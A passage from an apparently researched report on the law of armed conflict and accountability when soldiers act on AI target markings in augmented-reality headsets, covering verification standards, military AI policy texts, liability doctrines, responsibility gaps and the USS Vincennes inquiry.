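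The standard protects soldiers from being judged in hindsight, so an investigator can't fault them because the rifle turned out to be a pipe. But it also covers information that a soldier could easily have obtained and didn't. If a glance at the corner of the display would have shown that the report was 40 minutes old, its age was reasonably available, whether or not the soldier looked.

A headset that shows less may therefore make its wearer easier to excuse. If the designers left the age off the display, the soldier has a better defence, because nobody could expect the soldier to know it. The commanders and officials who chose the display have a weaker defence, because they had time to ask for a better display. Sari cites the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp's view that states must develop information-gathering capabilities in line with their resources. If that is right, a rich army would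 find it hard to rely on ignorance caused by its own equipment.

States also disagree about how sure an attacker has to be. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but some doubt nearly always remains. An ICRC commentary says attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, which many lawyers consider unrealistic. Britain's manual applies the rule only where doubt is "substantial". Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, and rules out "mere speculation".

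In the hypothetical patrol described earlier, when few of the figures in view were hostile, a figure marked with a box had only a 27% chance of being hostile, which fails Norway's test. In a building from which someone had just fired, the chance was 89%, which passes that test and might or might not count as reasonable certainty. A soldier who knows only that there is a box therefore can't tell whether the evidence meets any of these standards. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage at stake and on the harm a misidentification would do. That makes it even harder to treat the box as sufficient by itself.

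### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to search for people alleged to have committed "grave breaches", the most serious violations, and bring them before a court. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law describes a broader duty for states to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their nationals or armed forces, and to prosecute the suspects where appropriate.

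Only a suspected crime triggers the duty to investigate, though many armies look into civilian deaths anyway under their own rules. An honest and reasonable mistake is generally not a crime, but an inquiry can't tell whether a mistake was honest and reasonable without finding out what the soldier knew. If the soldier's defence is that the headset marked the man, the inquiry must establish whether the marking was there and what it showed to test that defence properly. The duty therefore gives states a strong reason to preserve the display and its sources, although no treaty spells this out. It gives them less reason to find out why the detector scored a warm shape as a rifleman, since the soldier couldn't have known that when deciding to fire.

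Israel's Supreme Court came closer to requiring an explanation of how attackers identified a target. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, the court required information that was "most thoroughly verified" before an attack on a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities. It also called for an independent investigation afterward, covering how precisely the attackers had identified the person. If software had supplied the identification, investigators could hardly avoid asking how it worked and how often it was wrong. However, the judgment binds only Israel, and it concerned planned strikes on particular people, where staff had time to build a file that a soldier in an alley would not have.

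### Does verifying a target mean explaining the marking?

Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target belongs to a lawful category, and confirming that the person about to be attacked is the person the evidence is about. The paper is about autonomous weapons, which may carry out some of these steps. When a soldier wearing a headset pulls the trigger, people remain responsible for every step.

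At the window, gathering information means looking at the man as well as the box, and perhaps asking over the radio whether anyone else has seen him. Deciding on the category means asking whether a man with a rifle in this village is a fighter or, for example, a shopkeeper guarding his stock. Confirming the identity means checking that he is the gunman the drone crew reported 40 minutes ago, since that man may have left and someone else may have come to the window. Norway's manual requires attackers to identify a person again if they have lost sight of him. Even if the information in the box is correct, the headset may have drawn the box on the wrong window.

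An explanation of the marking would help most with judging reliability. The Pentagon's law of war manual lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of information as its first feasible precaution. An expert manual on air and missile warfare calls for sources that are "sufficiently up-to-date and reliable". Denmark's manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. Two symbols copied from one drone feed would not meet the Danish standard, so these manuals give some legal weight to where information comes from.

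The duty to verify is best read as a duty to have good reason to rely on a system's output. An explanation can supply part of that reason, and so can a test. Soldiers rely on binoculars without understanding optics, and a commander could have good grounds for relying on a detector because testers had found it accurate at the range and in the light in which it is being used. The rules therefore don't require anyone to know why a neural network gave an image a high score.

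Still, the duty to do "everything feasible" may require people to use an explanation that is already available. Sari argues that if humans can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine can, the duty requires them to take part, other things being equal. The same reasoning seems to require checking a report's age when that takes one second and nobody is shooting. But it does not follow that the army had to build a headset that displays the age.

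The need for an explanation also depends on what the software detects. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy, a loitering munition, looks for hostile radars' emissions, which are what make the radars targets. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, recognises learned visual features that tend to accompany the right kind of target, so its reliability depends on how closely those features match the legal category. A detector in a headset relies on features even more loosely connected to that category. It treats a long, thin shape as a sign of a rifle, and a rifle as a sign of membership of an enemy force. Engineers and lawyers who review such a detector before soldiers use it have good reason to ask which features it responds to, because a test might not include farmers with hoes, whom the detector could mistake for enemy fighters.

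### Texts that mention explanation

The Pentagon adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, including one called "traceable". Its Directive 3000.09 sets rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Sari still cites the January 2023 version as current. NATO adopted its own principles in October 2021, and allies commit to understandable AI under the one called "explainability and traceability". In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed.

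The United Nations text comes from a group of government experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the group's draft of 18 December 2025, and Sari describes the June 2026 revision. The ICRC published its position paper in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026 with a summary and editorial updates.

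| Text | Operative words | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI principles, 2020 | Relevant personnel "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology" | Internal US policy |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Interfaces "readily understandable to trained operators" | Binds the Pentagon's own staff |
| NATO principles, 2021 | AI will be "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Political commitment by allies |
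| Political Declaration, 2023 | Methods and data "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" | Not legally binding |
| UN draft, December 2025 | "Understandable human-machine interfaces" | Draft, binds nobody |
| UN draft, June 2026 | Critical functions "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" | Draft, binds nobody |
| ICRC paper, 2025 and 2026 | Ban on weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" | Recommendation to states |

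These words set different requirements. A red box is a readily understandable interface because any trained soldier knows what it means, but the soldier may not know why it is there. The Pentagon's principles and the Political Declaration concern "relevant" personnel, so an army could comply even if its riflemen didn't understand the system, as long as its engineers and auditors did. The ICRC's proposed ban concerns a weapon's effects, meaning what it will hit and what harm it will do. Someone could predict those effects well without being able to explain any individual detection.

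Directive 3000.09 comes closest to covering a headset. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes systems that cue possible targets to an operator, which is what target-marking software does. But a headset that isn't connected to a weapon may count only as a source of information. The ICRC paper expressly leaves out decision-support systems. The UN draft leaves out weapons that attack only targets a person has specifically chosen, so it would not cover a soldier who fires a rifle at a man the headset has marked. It could apply if the soldier used the headset to send out a munition that searches a valley for its own targets.

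The wording of the UN text changed repeatedly in 2026. The December draft included neither "traceable" nor "explainable". It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Under it, states "must" have effective mechanisms for investigating incidents, but only "should" provide understandable interfaces, training and measures against automation bias. Delegates discussed this draft in Geneva in March, as Varella (2026) reports, and the June revision added the stronger words on explanation. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) called the text a strong and sufficient basis for starting negotiations but wanted further prohibitions.

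The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records the chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarising the result. He mentioned a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, but did not mention traceable or explainable functions. Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair's summary doesn't prove that the group removed "explainable", but the June draft is not good evidence of what states finally accepted.

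Some governments also wanted to limit the legal effect of the agreed words. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye says it understands that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant human control. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 parties to the Convention failed in November to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. As of early December 2026, then, the UN process has produced no binding duty to make even an autonomous weapon explainable.

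### Why human control is not enough

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

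Even a written and detailed promise of this kind would not ensure that anyone could explain a decision, because a person can make the final choice with very little understanding of the information behind it. The soldier at the window has complete control of the rifle, which no software can fire, and can ignore the box. But the soldier can't say why the box appeared and may not know how much it affected the decision.

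An attack can also be easier to explain even though a human had much less control over it. Once someone has launched a Harpy, it can find and attack a radar without further human involvement. But if it kept a record of its flight, an investigator could probably learn that it had detected a particular signal and that the signal matched an entry in its library. That would be a fuller explanation than anyone could give for the red box.

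Governments that want to limit AI's role in killing have good reasons to insist on human control, since a person can notice that a man is surrendering or that the situation has changed. But human control can easily become a formality. Sari reports a worry among delegations in Geneva that a weapon could fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon if a person merely rubber-stamps the targets a machine proposes. An army could then claim that humans had made every decision, even if they could not justify any of them.

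### Must users understand it, or is a good test enough?

The ICRC takes the strongest position in favour of explanation. It argues that people who use an autonomous weapon must be able to judge in advance whether every possible strike will be lawful. If the system is so opaque that they can't understand, predict or explain its output, the ICRC considers the weapon indiscriminate and its use "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC's paper doesn't cover headsets, but a similar worry applies to a soldier who fires at a box on a headset's display without any idea of what might have made it appear.

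Prediction could be enough without explanation. If a commander knows from thousands of trials what a weapon will and won't hit, firing it isn't blind, even if nobody can explain how it recognises a tank. The ICRC's wording doesn't settle whether explanation is also required. In its paper's summary, the ICRC proposes prohibiting weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain, but the recommendations later in the paper use "and". A predictable but unexplainable weapon would fail a test that required all three abilities, but could pass one that prohibited only weapons for which people lacked all three.

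The ICRC's best reply is that predicting how a system will behave in war requires understanding it, because an enemy will try to fool its sensors in ways the testers never imagined. The paper compares this with guided bombs. A commander has to know whether a bomb uses GPS or a laser, because false GPS signals will mislead the first kind and smoke will defeat the second. A list of past hits would not be enough once the enemy had lit a smokescreen. However, the commander in this example needs only fairly general knowledge, which soldiers can learn in training, of what the sensor measures and what interferes with it, and doesn't need a reason for each output.

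In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Wood (2024) argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design systems and look for faults. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during an attack. If a person supervises it, a short explanation may omit the factor that caused the error, and a detailed one takes too long to read. Wood borrows an example in which software produced heat maps to support two labels for a photograph of a dog, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and the two maps were almost the same.

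Wood also worries that explanations could make armies careless. Officials might treat explainability as a formality when approving a system, or assume that soldiers who have trained on one system can safely use another because both provide explanations. Wood would rather have soldiers train with a particular system for a long time, as a handler does with a dog. The handler can't read the dog's mind but knows when to put it on a lead. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, including the kind that means food is nearby, and thinks a stranger with a written guide would do much worse.

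The comparison is a good one for predictability, but a headset differs from a dog in important ways. A handler usually sees what the dog was sniffing at, whereas a patrol that walks past a marked farmhouse may never learn whether there was a gunman inside. Without that feedback, soldiers could grow more confident over months of use without getting better at judging the headset's marks. A software update could also change how the detector behaves overnight. And Wood assumes that developers acting in good faith will set their systems to avoid false targets, even if that means missing real ones. Developers of a display that only advises a soldier might reasonably do the opposite, and mark every possible gunman.

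Wood could answer that these are reasons for better training, with honest feedback and fresh practice after each update, rather than for more text on the display. That answer is strong when the explanation is a heat map or a list of neural features, but weaker when it is something like "reported 40 minutes ago". Even a soldier who knew the headset as well as Wood knows Buddy couldn't tell the age of a drone report from a plain red symbol. Wood also accepts that explanations help people work out what went wrong after a mistake. Investigators need that help, so the argument leaves a large role for explanation after a shooting, if not during one.

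A more sweeping position is that tested reliability is enough on its own. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because experience and trials had shown that it worked. Sari's view of the law is similar in that what matters is whether a machine can perform a part of verification to the standard the law demands of people. An accurate detector that nobody can explain would also protect civilians better than an inaccurate one with excellent explanations.

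A detector's reliability always depends on the conditions. Suppose testers try a detector on 10,000 images. It gets 96% of the 9,700 easy ones right, but only 60% of the 300 that show distant figures at dusk. Its overall score is (9,312 + 180) / 10,000, or about 95%. The army could truthfully advertise that figure, but it would badly mislead the soldier looking at the window.

Defenders of testing can reply that the army should measure each condition separately. They are right, but this takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a detector errs no more than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 trials in a row without an error, because a detector with a 1% error rate would pass that many only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Ten distances and ten levels of light make 100 combinations, which would require 30,000 trials without an error. Testing for rain, smoke or an enemy who has begun to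 carry weapons in sacks would require more. Explanations can help engineers decide which conditions to test. If a heat map shows that the detector is reacting to window frames, they know to photograph more windows.

Even with perfect test results, the soldier would still need an explanation of where the red symbol came from. Suppose the helmet's detector is right 99% of the time at that range and in that light. That figure applies only if the detector produced the symbol. If the symbol came from a drone crew's old report, the soldier couldn't use the detector's test results to judge whether it was right.

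## Who is accountable when an AI-informed decision is wrong?

When a soldier shoots the wrong person because of a box shown on a headset display, the victim's family, the army and perhaps a court will want someone to answer for it. As the Harvard legal paper *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025) points out, no international rule deals expressly with AI in war, so they have to rely on procedures that predate the technology. These procedures hold different people accountable and require different kinds of fault, so a soldier who committed no crime can still lose their career over the shooting.

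### Discipline, crime and command

Military discipline requires the least fault. An army can reprimand, demote or remove a soldier for breaking the rules of engagement, or simply for carelessness. In American military law, a soldier can be guilty of dereliction of duty through negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would have. An army can also discipline the staff officer who left an old report on the network. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that units need procedures to investigate and punish uses of AI that break either the law or the unit's own rules.

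A commander can still discipline a soldier who acted on an unexplained marking, because the commander can ask whether the soldier looked at the man or called for a second opinion. But a fair result is harder to reach if nobody knows whether the marking came from the helmet's camera or an old drone report, because it's then unclear which warnings from training the soldier should have remembered.

Criminal law requires much more. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter does not intend to attack a civilian, even if the mistake was foolish. Some tribunals have also accepted recklessness, and national law may treat a careless killing as manslaughter or negligent homicide. An unexplained marking usually helps the defence, because prosecutors have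 to prove beyond reasonable doubt what the soldier believed, and a recording of a red box on the civilian supports the soldier's claim of an honest mistake.

This defence has limits. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) compare launching an attack based on a system's output, without good reason to think the output reliable, to flipping a coin. Such an attack may be indiscriminate, and judges can sometimes infer from an indiscriminate attack that civilians were its real target. Their example is a commander using a command-post system, who would normally have more time than a patrol to check whether the output was reliable.

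Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if the commanders "knew, or had reason to know" of the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If a soldier made an honest mistake, there may be no such crime, and the headset does not count as a subordinate because it is equipment. The doctrine fits better if a patrol habitually shoots at every box the headset displays and its commander has let this continue.

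West also uses the term for commanders' own acts and omissions. The main questions are whether the commander reasonably understood how the system worked, authorised it only for suitable uses, and responded properly when it went wrong. A commander can fail on these points even if no one can explain the detector. Ten earlier complaints about boxes on farmers would be a good reason to stop using it at dusk. But if the cause of the latest box is unknown, the commander can argue that those complaints concerned a different fault.

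### States and suppliers

A claim against a state doesn't require a guilty individual. The claimant has to show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke an international obligation. The first is easy to show for an army, because whatever its soldiers do in a war counts as the state's conduct, even when they exceed their orders. As Zigane explains in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (2026), a state can also be responsible for knowingly helping another state to commit a violation. This could matter if allied armies share target data.

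West concludes that states that want the benefits of unpredictable systems must accept responsibility for unlawful attacks that result. However, a mistaken killing isn't automatically a violation, because the law requires reasonable efforts to verify a target, not certainty. If everyone took reasonable care, the state may legally owe the victim's family nothing, though it can choose to pay. A claimant doesn't need to identify which officer made the mistake, but does need evidence that the precautions were inadequate, and the accused state holds the logs that may contain it.

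If there was a violation, the state must stop it and make reparation. Zigane adds that any state may object to breaches of the basic rules of war and respond with lawful measures such as halting arms transfers. In practice, alliances and trade make governments reluctant to do so.

Suppliers have few direct duties under the law of war, because the Geneva Conventions bind states. According to Sari and Evans, British law makes it a crime for anyone, including a company's employees, to help commit a grave breach, but the offences concern what happens in war, not how a company designs its products. The duty to review new weapons also falls on governments, so a company can lawfully develop a system that would be illegal for any army to use.

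In the United States, lawsuits for damages are the more promising route against suppliers, because they usually require proof of negligence or a defective product, but not of intent. The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A pilot had drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, as the government's contract required. The court ruled that a supplier is protected from suits over a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers.

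The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) limits how far contractors can extend this protection. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed under the contractor Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, and an American soldier badly injured in the attack sued the company. The Army had found that Fluor failed to supervise the bomber. The court held, six to three, that working in a war zone did not shield the company from claims over conduct the government had neither ordered nor authorised.

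The majority repeated an example from *Boyle*. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. By analogy, if the Army required a headset to detect 90% of gunmen but left the method to the company, a suit over a hidden flaw in the method might go ahead, though a suit over a threshold the Army had specified probably would not.

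Foreign victims may do much worse in court than American soldiers. Relatives of people who died when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner sued the United States for negligence and the builders of the ship's Aegis defence system for design defects. The Ninth Circuit (1992), a federal appeals court, ruled against them on both claims. It is unclear whether *Hencely* would help the family of a man shot in a village abroad. Congress could restore broader protection for contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...* (2026).

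A plaintiff who can't explain the marking will struggle to show that a defect caused the death. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and make its engineers testify, which could be a family's best chance of finding out why the headset drew the box. The dissenting judges in *Hencely* objected that Fluor might use the same process to demand sensitive files and question commanders about their decisions, which they considered a danger to the conduct of war.

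### Could it be that nobody is responsible?

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would cause some harms for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. People are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the user through the operating instructions. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

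This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The maker couldn't have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, and the building's owner couldn't have either. Matthias thought human supervision would often fail too, since a supervisor can't correct a machine that has information they lack.

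*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. Suppose an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could choose the wrong targets, and they couldn't control what it learned later. The officer who launched it didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that someone must be able to take responsibility for each death in war, as a minimal form of respect for the enemy, and concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

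*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects this argument as resting on an incoherent assumption. The argument does involve a tension, because the machine has to decide enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but not enough to bear any itself. Sparrow replies that child soldiers are in this position, since they make real choices without being fully answerable for them. This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but most people would blame the commander who armed the child, so the comparison does little to show that nobody is responsible.

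West considers the supposed gap exaggerated for a more practical reason. Many civilian deaths in war involve no crime, whatever the weapon, so the proper test is whether AI makes it harder to hold people liable than before. That was already difficult because many people help build and use any modern weapon, and intent is hard to prove.

Most of the argument doesn't carry over to a headset. The soldier chooses whether to shoot. Engineers normally train a detector before the army issues it and, unlike the lift, it then gives the same output for the same image until the next update. Its individual mistakes may be surprising, but testers can measure how often it makes them. An officer who approves it can therefore know what risk they are accepting, as with artillery shells that sometimes land off target. Matthias anticipated this point and replied that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular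 error. That is true, but someone who accepts a 5% error rate on other people's behalf has made a decision and can be asked to defend it.

Part of the argument does carry over, as Sparrow noticed. Engineers were then developing cockpit displays in which AI would turn radar data into icons marking each aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow asked whether we could still hold a pilot responsible for acting on a wrong icon. A soldier with a headset is in the same position. The soldier controls the trigger but may be unable to know the facts, and Matthias's condition requires both control and knowledge. If the engineers and commanders also acted reasonably, there may be nobody to blame.

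This would not be enough to condemn the headset on Sparrow's terms. Sparrow accepts that accidents without a culprit happen in every war, and objects to weapons that typically cause them. A rare, unforeseeable error in a well-tested headset would be such an accident. But if the headset made an error at dusk and nobody had tested it at dusk, the culprit would be whoever decided to issue it anyway.

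### When the soldier takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes the opposite danger, that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure. Elish argues that this protects the system and the people who designed and managed it, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of how much water was left, and the operators relied on misleading readings. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission called for better control-room design, but still wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident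 would have been minor.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but argues that they took too much of the blame compared with those who designed the control room and with managers who had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident. Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common misplaced blame is. Soldiers plausibly face the same risk, though, because it may take months to find out who else was at fault. The investigating officers may also belong to the army that bought the headset and wants to keep using it.

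A single mistaken shot could create both a responsibility gap and a crumple zone, although the two seem contradictory. A court might acquit the soldier because he or she honestly believed the box displayed in the headset, while the army might end the soldier's career for carelessness. The people who chose the headset might not have to answer for that choice in either proceeding.

### May a soldier rely on the headset?

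The most direct legal analysis of military AR is Lawless and Nasu's *Augmented Reality Battlefield* (2022), a post for West Point's Lieber Institute. It would protect soldiers from much of this blame. Soldiers told by their superiors to wear a headset often have no choice but to trust that someone has checked it, so a soldier who uses it to identify a target would "ordinarily" be entitled to rely on its data. Commanders are ultimately responsible for making sure the device works reliably, including in bad conditions and when an enemy feeds it false signals.

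This is a sensible division of labour, since a rifleman can't audit a neural network. But a soldier who is entitled to treat the data as accurate may still not have enough of it to justify shooting. Lawless and Nasu say that an image of a group of people may not justify an attack unless the army knows that only enemy fighters are in the area. Otherwise the soldier needs further signs, such as uniforms or weapons. On this view, a red box alone would often not be enough, even if the soldier had every reason to trust the headset.

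One step in their argument also fits a rifleman poorly. They cite a British statement that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. This makes sense for a gunner firing at coordinates on an officer's order, but a soldier deciding whether to shoot a man at a window usually has the authority to hold fire and can do so by not pulling the trigger.

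Sari and Evans give a command-post example that helps to show when reliance stops being reasonable, though they don't discuss headsets. The example comes from a set of "AI Ethics Playing Cards" that a British defence laboratory helped to develop. A commander follows a system's recommendation to launch an urgent strike, but the system had flawed information about civilian movements, and the strike kills too many civilians. The card's commentary raises the question of whether the commander or the developers are responsible.

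Sari and Evans conclude that the commander almost certainly broke the law. The system gave no clear reasons and did not flag its uncertainty, but this did not reduce the commander's duty to have good grounds for trusting it and to consider other available information. Commanders can rely on the work of experts instead of testing such systems themselves. If the commander had fulfilled this duty, the deaths could have resulted from an honest and reasonable mistake, which would not be a violation.

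For a headset, this account qualifies Lawless and Nasu's without contradicting it. The soldier's grounds for trusting the device come from training and from the army's decision to issue it. The other available information includes whatever the soldier can see and hear. Sari and Evans expect less certainty from a patrol in an ambush than from a headquarters that can choose when to act, so a soldier under fire can rely on the box after a much briefer look, but a soldier who had time to look and didn't would not be entitled to rely on it.

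### One wrong box, five causes

In each version of the case below, the headset marks the man with the pipe as hostile, the soldier shoots him, and the soldier later says that the headset had marked him.

| Why the box was wrong | Who plausibly answers first | What could shift the blame |
|---|---|---|
| An old drone report stayed on the network | The staff who managed the reports | The display showed the report's age |
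| The headset put a real gunman's box on the wrong window | Depends on why the box was out of place | The soldier had skipped an alignment check |
| Commanders approved a low threshold | Those commanders | They had told the patrol how often boxes would be wrong |
| The supplier hid a known defect | The supplier | The army's own tests had revealed it |
| The soldier ignored evidence in plain sight | The soldier | A commander had ordered the patrol to trust the boxes |

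Leaving an old report on the network is careless, so it is naturally a matter for discipline, and it is not a war crime without intent. But if one clerk had to manage 500 reports by hand, the officer who decided not to have them deleted automatically may deserve more of the blame. The state could also be responsible if the army had no reasonable system for removing old reports.

The misplaced box is the version most likely to mislead investigators. The detector's log would show that it had correctly found a gunman, so someone who checked only the log might conclude that the technology had worked and the soldier had shot the wrong man. Accountability also depends on why the box was misplaced. A badly made sensor points to the supplier, and a known weakness at long range points to whoever approved the headset for use at 150 metres. If the cause was an unforeseeable hardware failure, nobody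 may be at fault. West calls this a malfunction and sees no accountability gap in it, because other weapons malfunction too.

With the low threshold, the headset works as designed. The supplier has a strong defence under *Boyle* if the Army approved the setting and the supplier warned the Army about the false marks. Matthias discusses a similar choice by the programmers of software that diagnoses lung cancer, who accepted more false alarms to avoid missing tumours. He thought this was the best they could do because a false alarm was less dangerous than a missed tumour, but a false alarm on a headset may get someone killed.

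Much therefore depends on what the commanders told soldiers to do about a marked figure. If nine in ten figures marked at the threshold are harmless, commanders can reasonably tell soldiers to look at every one. Telling them to shoot every one would mean accepting in advance that many of the dead would be civilians. A prosecutor could use the approved threshold as evidence that the commanders knew this.

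A supplier that knew its detector mistook pipes for rifles at dusk but said nothing could not claim to have given the warning that *Boyle* requires. The government might also sue it for fraud. It would be much harder to convict the supplier's managers of aiding a war crime, because a soldier who made an honest mistake probably didn't commit one. Commanders would have a good excuse unless reasonable testing would have exposed the problem.

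In the last version, it is midday and the man is 20 metres away, carrying the pipe and a bag of tools and waving at the patrol. The soldier shoots anyway because the box is red. The soldier is not entitled to rely on the headset here, and could face discipline or a homicide charge. If prosecutors can prove that the soldier recognised the man as a civilian, the shooting is a war crime. This may be hard to prove because the soldier may have looked at the box and hardly noticed the man. A commander who had ordered soldiers to trust the boxes over their own eyes should also be held accountable.

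Suppose the shooting happened at dusk, as in the original story, and nobody kept the logs. Investigators rule out the last version because so little was visible. After some tests, they estimate a 40% chance that the cause was an old report, 30% that it was a badly chosen threshold, 20% that it was a box misplaced by careless army technicians, and 10% that it was a defect hidden by the supplier. Different people would be at fault in each case.

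The investigators are then certain that somebody was at fault, but each explanation is less than 50% likely. A civil claim usually needs more than 50%, and a criminal conviction needs much more. This looks like Matthias's responsibility gap, but it comes from missing evidence, not from a machine that nobody could control. A record of where the box came from could have closed the gap. The missing evidence matters less in a claim against the state, because the first three explanations all involve the state's own army and add up to 90%. The soldier is the easiest person to blame, being the only one whose part in the death is certain, but wasn't at fault in any of the four remaining explanations.

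## What have inquiries into mistaken strikes been able to establish?

No published inquiry appears to concern a shot that a soldier fired because of a marking in an AR headset. The US Army never fielded IVAS as standard equipment, and the SBMC devices are still prototypes, so there may have been no such shot. The closest cases involve a warship, missile batteries and a command-post targeting system. The people involved had more equipment, and often more time, than a soldier on patrol, so the cases reveal little about how strongly an overlay influences a soldier. But they show how much investigators can reconstruct after a machine has contributed to a fatal mistake.

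Inquiries into mistaken strikes can fail because of technical opacity, secrecy or poor record-keeping. Technical opacity means nobody can work out why a system produced its output, even with all the data. Secrecy means somebody has the answer, or could get it, but won't share it. Poor record-keeping means the data don't exist, or are somewhere the people who need them won't look. A bereaved family may hear nothing in any of these cases, but explainable AI addresses only technical opacity.

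### The tapes from the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain, Will Rogers, believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards the ship. He decided to fire 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat.

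The ship's Aegis combat system taped its radar tracks of aircraft and the identification codes their transponders sent back. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, which compared the tapes with the crew's statements. Several crew members said the aircraft had been descending, but according to the tapes it had climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. Data from a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, agreed with the tapes. Without these records, Fogarty would have had to rely on sailors who agreed with one another, in good faith, about a descent that had not happened.

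The crew had also reported a transponder code that they associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner was sending only a civilian one. Fogarty's team found that the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport, which civilian and military aircraft shared. A sailor had set the equipment to read codes from the area around the airport and had not moved the setting as the airliner flew away. The reading may have been correct but attached to the wrong aircraft. A headset might make a similar error by detecting a real gunman but drawing the box around the wrong window.

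The reported descent is harder to explain. The investigators thought that stress, and the belief that an F-14 was approaching, had led a sailor to distort the numbers unconsciously, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Dotterway pointed to another possibility in a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read accurate figures for the wrong aircraft. The display made either mistake easier, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive numbers on a small readout.

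The tapes therefore established what the system had measured, but not why people believed something else. Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as overriding a correct identification, which slightly overstates what the combat system did. Its measurements were correct, but the crew had to work out from them that the aircraft was an airliner.

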